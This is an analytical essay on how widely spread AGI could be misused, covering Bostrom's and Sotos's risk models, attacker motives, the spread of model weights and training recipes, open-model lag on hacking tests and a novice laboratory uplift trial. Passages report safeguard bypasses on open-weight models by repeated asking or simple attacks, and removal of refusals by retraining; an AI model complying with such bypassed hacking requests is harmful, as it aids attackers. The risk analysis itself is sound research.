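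The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world in which that condition does hold. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind the atomic bomb. Bostrom supposes that a bomb had not needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Bostrom calls this "easy nukes".

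Bostrom then considers what Szilard and the US government could have done. Szilard could ask other physicists not to publish, but he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. The government could close university physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In what he calls the optimistic version, governments keep order through constant surveillance.

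He uses the story to define a kind of technology so destructive and easy to use that, under present conditions, it makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He counts as devastation the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He calls the people who would cause it the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

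Bostrom's most useful point for AGI is that a weapon can be dangerous because it is very easy to use or because it is very destructive. He compares two weapons, each of which would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. The first is a bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons. It would make well-funded terrorist groups more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. The second is a microbe that could kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks the microbe would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

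A person with a bomb that is very easy to make, on the other hand, could not devastate civilisation alone, since it would be hard to carry bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The danger comes from hundreds of people who each destroy one city.

Bostrom says that the existence of people who want to cause mass destruction "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, if any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to. The law of large numbers is the theorem that averages settle down as the number of trials grows, so a billion people with a one-in-a-million chance each would include about 1,000 attackers. The law doesn't establish whether the chance is one in a million or one in a trillion, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that the chance is appreciable. Bostrom also leaves open whether any technology this dangerous remains to be discovered.

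### Sotos's model of widely held biotechnology

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos turned the same idea into a model of how long a civilisation lasts. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. He suggested that civilisations develop biotechnology to cure disease, the knowledge spreads, and somebody eventually uses it to destroy their civilisation.

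In this model, E is the number of people, groups or governments who could end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). When P is small, civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years.

Sotos puts today's E at about two, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology could raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million author names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms. He is estimating how many people could use a dangerous technique that nobody has yet described.

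In one of Sotos's examples, 10,000 people have the means to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing so. Civilisation's median survival time is about 700 years, but the chance of destruction reaches 1 per cent after ten years. Sotos thinks governments should plan around the shorter time, because they need to develop defences before the risk becomes large. In a second example, a million hospital workers routinely write genetic programs for viruses that treat cancer. To keep the ten-year risk at 1 per cent, each worker's chance of ending civilisation would have to be less than one in a billion per year. Sotos says this may be impossible, given human nature.

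According to his summary, the model predicts a median survival time of decades to centuries for humanity, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. This prediction depends heavily on P, which he assumes rather than measures. With 180,000 holders, the median is 39 years if P is one in ten million and 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. The database search gives some evidence of how many people have relevant training, but not of how many would kill.

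For simplicity, Sotos also assumes that the holders act independently, that the weapon never fails and that its first use ends civilisation. He keeps E constant too, which is optimistic if the technology is spreading. When he lets E grow by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. A defence could reduce E to zero, but he argues that attackers might then find a different weapon that needs a different defence.

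An earlier model shows how a long average time to extinction can hide an early disaster. According to Sotos, Cooper (2013) imagined ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a germ that kills half the population, and found that extinction would take 8,000 years on average. But at those odds, attacks would begin at a rate of 1,000 a year. Most of humanity would presumably die very early, leaving too few survivors to produce many attackers for most of the 8,000 years.

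### Ability and motive

Amodei gives a reason to think that P could rise along with the number of holders as weapons spread. Large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive, and he argues that one person has rarely had both and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone who can release a plague is probably a resourceful, disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate and a promising career to lose, and few such people want to kill huge numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, and may be able to carry out a school shooting, but he probably cannot make a plague.

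A simple calculation shows how much this separation protects us. Suppose that among a billion adults, one in a million wants to commit mass murder and one in 100,000 has the skill to release a plague. Then 1,000 people have the motive and 10,000 have the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, and it is even lower if skilled people are less inclined to kill than others. If an AI system gives everyone the skill, the number with both rises to 1,000. So the good behaviour of today's experts would be a poor guide to P once everyone had their abilities.

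One exception Amodei names is Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Another is Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. A third is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with sarin. None of them used a contagious germ, and Amodei attributes this to a lack of ability. That is plausible for Aum, which tried to make biological weapons and failed, but less certain for the other two, who may not have wanted to start an epidemic.

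Studies that find many terrorists to be relatively well educated seem to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and the motive to do harm are negatively correlated. Amodei replies that we should expect this finding if attacks are difficult, because only able people can carry them out. He predicts that if AI removed the difficulty, many less able people with the same motive would join them, as already happens with crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings. His reply resolves the contradiction, but a handful of famous cases can't establish that the correlation holds across the population.

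Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use AI for biological attacks even if it would help them. Most individual attackers are disturbed people who may lack the patience for a project that takes months. Biological weapons could also infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular victims, and don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei would bet against biological attacks the moment they become widely possible. But he thinks the risk is serious across millions of people over a few years, because motives change and some terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have been very patient.

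His point about patience is weaker than he suggests, at least for powerful AI as he defines it. Such a system can work alone for weeks, order materials and direct experiments, so an attacker could leave most of the work to it. The other reasons for reluctance would remain. For example, AI would not make a contagious disease appeal to someone who wants to be seen with a gun.

### Who wants mass death

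Researchers know much more about dangerous technologies than about the people who might use them to destroy humanity. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, pointed out that a tool can cause an existential catastrophe only when somebody uses it, whether by mistake or in an act of terror, and said that no scholar had yet studied the people who might do this.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that several terrorist groups and other violent actors have shown an interest in causing existential harm, but that their ambition has far exceeded their capability. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* lists three possible motives for causing such harm. Some people believe they should bring about a prophesied apocalypse, as Aum's leader did. Others have lost hope for the environment and may see humanity as the cause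 of the damage. Others want to end all suffering, which could justify ending all life under an extreme form of the philosophy called negative utilitarianism.

This research shows that some people want mass death, but it doesn't show how many. Aum is valuable evidence because it made an attempt, which is stronger evidence than an interest in destroying humanity.

Feltes (2021) explains that many security analysts consider mass-casualty attacks with nuclear devices or weaponised microbes improbable because terrorists would find such weapons hard to acquire. These low estimates are therefore not evidence that few terrorists want the weapons. If AI made them easier to acquire, analysts would have to raise their estimates even if nobody's motives had changed.

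Most violent people don't seek human extinction. Robbers want money, abusive husbands want control, and many political terrorists want territory or concessions for a community that a contagious germ would also endanger. Counting everyone who commits violence would therefore greatly exaggerate P for a weapon that could kill everyone.

The objection is weaker for less destructive weapons. In the easy-nukes story, each bomber may want only to destroy one hated city, not to end civilisation. An extortionist may only want money, but he could still end up using the weapon. Amodei adds that advances in biology may one day allow attacks on people with a particular ancestry, which would attract killers who want to spare their own group. Estimates of P should therefore specify the weapon, because someone who would never release a global plague might use something more selective.

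### Copycats and common causes

The formulas assume that each holder decides alone, but violent people influence one another. Amodei describes styles of mass murder as a grotesque kind of fad. Serial killers, who often copied famous predecessors, were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s. He knows of no technological change that explains the shift. Bostrom likewise expects that one nuclear attack in his imagined world would show everybody that such attacks were possible and lead more people to consider one.

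Copying can make the formula overestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose there is one attack a year on average, but attacks come in bursts of five. A burst then happens about once every five years, so the chance of at least one attack in a given year is about 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if attacks were independent. Average deaths are the same, but they are concentrated in fewer and much worse years. Bursts therefore lower the risk to civilisation if a single attack would end it, and raise the risk if civilisation could survive one attack but not five close together.

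A first attack could also lower the risk of another. Governments would probably tighten controls, and the public would accept measures it had previously rejected. Sotos leaves out such reactions because his model assumes that the first attack leaves nobody able to react, but they could matter a great deal for weapons that kill thousands or even millions.

Uncertainty about P has a similar effect to copying. Suppose a million people hold a weapon, and we think it equally likely that none of them would ever use it or that each has a two-in-a-million chance of using it each year. The average chance per holder is one in a million, which would give a 63 per cent risk of an attack in the first year. The correct figure is 43 per cent, because there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody would ever use the weapon. Over a century, using the average makes an attack seem practically certain, but the correct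 figure is only 50 per cent. Sotos claims that a spread of values around the average P always makes survival less likely, but this is true only if the holders differ from one another, not if we are unsure of a value of P that they all share.

### A probability nobody has measured

We could learn little about P from a good safety record. Suppose 100,000 people held a weapon for ten years, a total of a million holder-years, and nobody used it. A statistician could then conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that P was below about three in a million per year. If P were that high and a million people obtained the weapon, the chance of an attack within a year would be 95 per cent. Showing that P was below one in a billion would take about three billion holder-years without an attack. Nobody can gather this kind of evidence for AGI before people have it.

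The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the whole line of thought. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, he notes that many people in technology say small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already under way. It is a weaker objection to the argument about AGI, which concerns abilities that small groups have not had, so statistics on past attacks could not yet reflect them.

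Hanson also worries that reasoning from very unlikely but extreme scenarios leads to bad policy. The formulas can be misused in this way, because anyone who is free to choose P can get almost any answer from them.

One safeguard is to work backwards from a risk that people would accept. Suppose they would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that someone uses a weapon capable of killing millions. If a million people had the weapon, each could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it. If all eight billion or so people in the world had it and were equally restrained, only about eight would use it each year. Anyone who thinks such misuse would be manageable without restricting access or stopping most attacks has to believe that about that few people would be willing to kill.

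## What a recipe for AGI contains and how it spreads

The number of people who could misuse an AGI depends on what they would first need to obtain. A person might use a model that somebody else runs, have a copy of one, or know how to build one. Bengio counts both the algorithms and the parameters as the recipe, but the two are better separated when judging misuse, because a lone attacker could do far more with a finished model than with instructions for building one.

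### Using a model, holding its weights and knowing the recipe

Most people use a hosted model, which stays on its developer's computers and answers requests sent over the internet. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples). The developer can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns, ban users and withdraw the model. Attackers find wordings that get past the refusals, but a developer who notices can fix the weakness for every user at once.

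A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer who releases weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The released model may still refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often train it to comply.

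Some attackers would not need to retrain it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against protected versions of Claude. This comparison calls for some caution because the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Zhipu AI, but AISI's experience with DeepSeek is consistent with their findings.

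Someone with the weights still needs computers to run them. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's set-up for running the model lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a September 2026 report by Mozilla. Most people who downloaded the model could not run it on their own computers, but they could rent machines or pay a company that hosts open models. This can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company could watch for misuse, but a customer it banned could go to another.

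Someone who knows the recipe can build a new model with whatever goals they like and no safety training. They can also build better models later, whereas downloaded weights improve only with further training. But they need much more than knowledge. Bengio wrote in 2024, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, that training such an AI takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. The recipe would therefore be of little use to a lone murderer, like the bomb design that three physicists produced in the Nth Country Experiment, which only a government could build.

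| Access | What the holder can do | What the developer can still do | What else the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Give it tasks and sometimes fine-tune it | Refuse, monitor, ban, repair safeguards, withdraw the model | An account and some money |
| Weights | Run, copy and retrain the model, and remove its refusals | Nothing about copies already made | Computers, bought or rented |
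| Recipe | Build new models with any goals, and improve them | Nothing | Data, engineers and a very large amount of compute |

Bengio's argument about one or a few people is therefore most convincing when the recipe includes the weights. He seems to have had this in mind in 2023, when he wrote that any hacker could probably add their own instructions to an open-source model that somebody else had trained.

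### The parts of the recipe

Algorithms are the mathematical design of a model and the procedure that adjusts its weights during training. Many are public. For example, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. But leading developers now keep their newest improvements secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023.

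Developers also need code that implements the algorithms. In his 2025 talk, Bengio described a range of openness, with open-weight models roughly in the middle. Their makers share the weights and the code to run them, but not the training code and data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that most Chinese developers publish source code as well as weights.

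The training data is harder to obtain. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires of open source models. Much of the raw text is on the internet, but developers mostly don't disclose how they select and mix it, or what exercises they use in the later stages of training.

Training know-how is what developers learn by trying things. Pilz and colleagues point out that training on a very large number of chips is a difficult engineering problem, so money for compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reports in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can study what their richer rivals have done, spend much more on experiments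 than on their final training runs. If published methods were complete, they could skip most of those experiments.

Compute is the only part that people can neither copy nor teach, because every additional chip has to come out of a factory.

### Routes of spread

A published recipe or a model with open weights is available to everyone at once. According to Luong, by March 2026 people had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The supply of strong open models depends on a small number of companies, whose decisions are hard to predict because companies often change their minds about openness. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024 and that the company later backed away from them. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released the weights of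 its R1 model.

A thief gets a finished model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A file the size of Kimi K3's weights takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so size alone wouldn't stop a thief who had gained access. A government that stole a model for its own advantage would have reason to keep it secret. The danger from individuals would then rise only if somebody leaked the model.

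Staff who change jobs take with them the know-how that papers leave out. In 2023 Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly this way, because the leading developers had stopped describing their work. This helps organisations that can hire such people. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. A murderer who hired a team of them would also risk one of them refusing to help or going to the police.

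A rival can also learn from a model without seeing its weights. It asks the hosted version many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar accusation against Moonshot from Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser. The accusers are a competitor and a rival government, but the technique works. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 for R1.

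Small copies lose breadth before they lose narrow skills. The version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics, but only 33.8 per cent on GPQA, a test of advanced science, where R1 scored 71.5 per cent. This would handicap a company that wants a general product, but would matter less to an attacker who needs one narrow skill.

Other developers can rediscover a recipe without any contact with the original developer. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasons at length before it answers, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although its makers had published few details. A developer that keeps its method secret still can't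 hide that the method works, and knowing this saves newcomers from many doubts.

Publication and open weights help individuals directly. Theft, hiring, distillation and rediscovery mostly increase the number of organisations that can build a strong model, but this also matters for individuals, because they need only one of those organisations to publish or leak its model. Suppose each developer of a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance per year (an invented figure) of publishing the weights or letting them leak. The chance of at least one release in a year is then 36 per cent with two developers and 89 per cent with ten.

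### How fast the cost of training falls

Training a model to a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in a formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given sum of money buys higher performance (the performance effect).

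They illustrate this with a capability that no one can yet afford to produce. As efficiency improves, the biggest spenders produce it first, then a medium-sized company can afford to, and eventually an individual can. By then the biggest spenders have more capable models, so they keep their lead even though the original capability has spread to everyone.

Whether this lead protects anybody depends on the weapon. An attacker using a germ needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and someone else's better model doesn't help the victims unless it can produce a defence in time. The access effect therefore determines when misuse becomes possible. Because of the performance effect, the richest developers can see dangerous abilities before they spread, provided they test for them. Pilz and colleagues warn that some of these abilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available.

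They also name an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders reach a capability first. Some specialised models need so little compute that cost was never much of a barrier to building them. An early version of AlphaFold used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen.

Now suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost of matching it then falls by a factor r each year. The time until it costs $1 million, a thousandth as much, is:

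years = ln(1,000) / ln(r)

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $333 million | $111 million | 6.3 |
| 6x | $167 million | $28 million | 3.9 |
| 16x | $63 million | $3.9 million | 2.5 |
| 60x | $17 million | $0.3 million | 1.7 |

The 3x rate is close to several older measurements that Pilz and colleagues collected. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months, and chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by about 3.6x a year. The price of training one image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8x a year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what that model had cost two years earlier,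 a fall of 3.2x a year.

These figures are a weak guide to AGI. Most concern image recognition, one is a company's claim about its own product, and all stop at 2022. Even within image recognition, the total saving from algorithms that an earlier study found for 2012 to 2019 works out to only 1.7x a year. The 6x, 16x and 60x rates in the table are assumptions that show how much sooner the capability would spread if costs fell faster than in those years.

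A single dramatic case is a poor guide to how fast the cost of training falls. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, which had come out a few months earlier. Three such drops in a row would cut the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $1 million in about a year. But Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative and says that learning to build reasoning models improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, so there is little reason to expect such a gain every few months.

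The sum also covers only one training run, and a newcomer has to pay for experiments as well. The late stages of training make the cost more uncertain. Once a model has learned from text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, having it attempt large numbers of tasks and rewarding success. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can fully replace this, so poorer developers will probably still have to build the practice tasks and pay for the attempts. The old figures for image recognition are weak evidence of how quickly that work gets cheaper.

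A starting estimate of $1 billion is far too high, however, for someone who has published weights to work from. The original developer has already paid for the most expensive part, so they only have to adapt the result.

Running costs matter most for the kind of misuse that Bengio fears, where an autonomous system does the work of a whole organisation. He wrote in 2024 that, once training is over, a developer could run enough copies to equal hundreds of thousands of workers. Running that many takes the developer's chips. A person with one server could run only a few copies of the same model, which would give them the skill of an expert but not the labour of a large staff. One copy acting as an adviser may be enough for designing a pathogen, but attacking thousands of companies at once takes a lot of computers.

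### How far open models are behind

The best available measure of spread is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure of 93 days. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model on public sale had first reached its score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day for every day without a better open model. The lag at release has varied considerably between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130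 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

The lag has been longer in hacking. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from four months before. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI's earlier internal tests of models from January to September 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months.

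The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may not be closing. Shortly after AISI's analysis, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months on Epoch AI's own tests.

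All these measures could overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. It adds that private testers often use open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly and so exaggerate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, objects that standard tests give every model the same simple tools, although developers train their models to work with better ones. Models with high scores aren't always useful for work, either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

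The comparison is also between models on large, professionally run machines. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. This is a bigger drop than a four-month lag would suggest. But according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, as of August 2025 models that run on consumer graphics cards had caught up with the frontier, meaning the best models of any given time, within a year.

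These figures don't measure how fast the recipe itself spreads. The companies behind the best open models have skilled researchers and a lot of chips, so a lag of 93 days between two such companies doesn't mean that a small group could train a similar model. But people who download the weights don't have to train anything, so the lag is the relevant figure for them.

### Why a few months is not a barrier

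Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and open models follow four months later. Defenders with access to the closed model have until May to prepare. After that, anyone can download a model with that ability, and nobody can recall it. In the earlier example of a million holders who each have a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the 63 per cent yearly chance of an attack would start in May instead of January. A lag of 14 months would only delay that risk until March of the following year.

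The months of warning are useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. A software company may be able to find and fix a flaw within weeks, but hospitals take much longer to replace old equipment, and a government could easily need more than four months to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

Mythos Preview shows how quickly the time can pass. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its lag figures whether open models would match this jump in ability. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. Barry's result suggests that GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models by half a year, but defenders have to worry about what a model can do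 even when better ones exist.

### Compute as a chokepoint

Although old capabilities get cheaper, new ones have been getting more expensive. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. If the first AGI cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, the cost would take another 2.1 years to reach $1 million if it fell by a factor of 3 each year, but only about seven more months if it fell by a factor of 60.

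A few organisations also control most of the chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If well-funded Chinese companies struggle to get enough chips, a terrorist group would have no hope of getting enough to train its own AGI.

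Epoch AI doubts that clever methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Richer developers also invent new methods, and they can copy whatever their poorer rivals publish. A company that learned every detail of a new model on its release day might still need three months to train its own version, and the leaders would keep improving theirs in the meantime. Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

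This argument is useful for predicting who will lead, but less useful for estimating misuse, because followers with a fraction of the compute have stayed close. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A large advantage in chips seems to have given American companies a lead of less than a year most of the time. The lead could grow, since American companies are building far larger data centres and are starting to use their best models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening.

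Compute is a chokepoint somewhat like enriched uranium, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Bengio wrote in 2024 that hardware supply bottlenecks could help governments check whether others were keeping to a treaty on AGI, but that no reliable way to check existed yet.

The resemblance weakens with time, because the amount of fissile material a bomb requires stays much the same while the number of chips a given capability requires keeps falling. If algorithms alone became three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 40 of the same chips in six years. Companies can also smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and chips, unlike uranium, are in commercial use everywhere. Most importantly, controls on training don't stop people from using a model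 once its weights are public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

Bengio's condition is that many people have access to both code and hardware. This is not met for training frontier models, because nearly everyone still lacks the compute. It is largely met for running strong open models, at least among people who can rent machines. His critics are therefore right that a person with only the recipe couldn't build an AGI soon after the first one, but that is little reassurance if someone who has already built one publishes the weights.

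### Signs of faster or slower spread

The clearest evidence of faster spread would be a small team matching a recent frontier model without using anyone else's weights or outputs. If costs fall 3x a year, a tenfold drop takes about two years, so a team that did this within one year for a tenth of the original cost would show that the 3x estimate is too low. It would also be a bad sign if models that run on a single chip came within a few points of the best, or if a developer published everything needed to repeat a frontier training run, including the data. A leak of frontier weights would cut the lag for that model to almost nothing.

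Spread would be slower than the recent figures suggest if the lag on private tests grew well past a year, or if the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights. It would also be slower if late-stage training came to make up most of the cost and proved hard to make cheaper, because a newcomer with a complete description of the method would still have to pay most of that cost.

The published lag can mislead when developers keep their best models private. Raschka's method counts only models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private ones. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, rivals could not train on those models' outputs and would probably fall further behind. The measured lag could still shrink, because open models would be catching up with publicly available closed models that were no longer the best.

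## What AI now gives attackers, and whether defenders can keep up

A model adds to the risk of misuse only if it lets people do harm they could not have done without it. Researchers call this help "uplift". They usually measure it by comparing how often people succeed at a task with and without AI. If 5 per cent succeed without AI and 10 per cent with it, the risk ratio is 2, meaning that AI has doubled the chance of success.

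Marginal risk is the danger that a particular system adds to what attackers can already do, so estimates of it depend on what we assume they already have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a new model from the AI company Reflection, with Kimi K3, which attackers could already download. This is a sensible comparison for deciding whether to release Beam, but it could hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each of five new models raises an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent compared with the model before. Each release looks fairly harmless, but together they make success about two and a half times as likely. To find out how much AI has added in total, researchers have to compare attackers who use it with attackers who don't.

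### What each kind of evidence can show

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI. If the groups then perform very differently, AI is probably the reason. But the participants are volunteers rather than terrorists, and a trial takes months to run and analyse, so the models tested are old by the time the results are ready.

Capability tests, or benchmarks, give tasks directly to a model. Developers can repeat them on every new model, but the scores don't show whether an unskilled person could get the same help from the model or use that help in a laboratory.

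Real attacks are the most direct evidence that people want to use AI for harm and are able to. But nobody can rerun an attack without the AI to see what difference it made, or count the attacks that went unnoticed. If AI has played no part in biological attacks so far, this could mean that it doesn't help or that nobody has tried using it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest controlled trial of AI help with laboratory work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The trial ran for eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and 77 could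 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the two rates would have been almost equal.

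The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people succeeded without AI that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. More people with AI managed to grow cells (69 per cent, against 55 per cent of those without it), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the steps of the other tasks. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned in advance.

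The benefit may have been modest partly because laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people may learn better by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, later studied participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the models had also given bad advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

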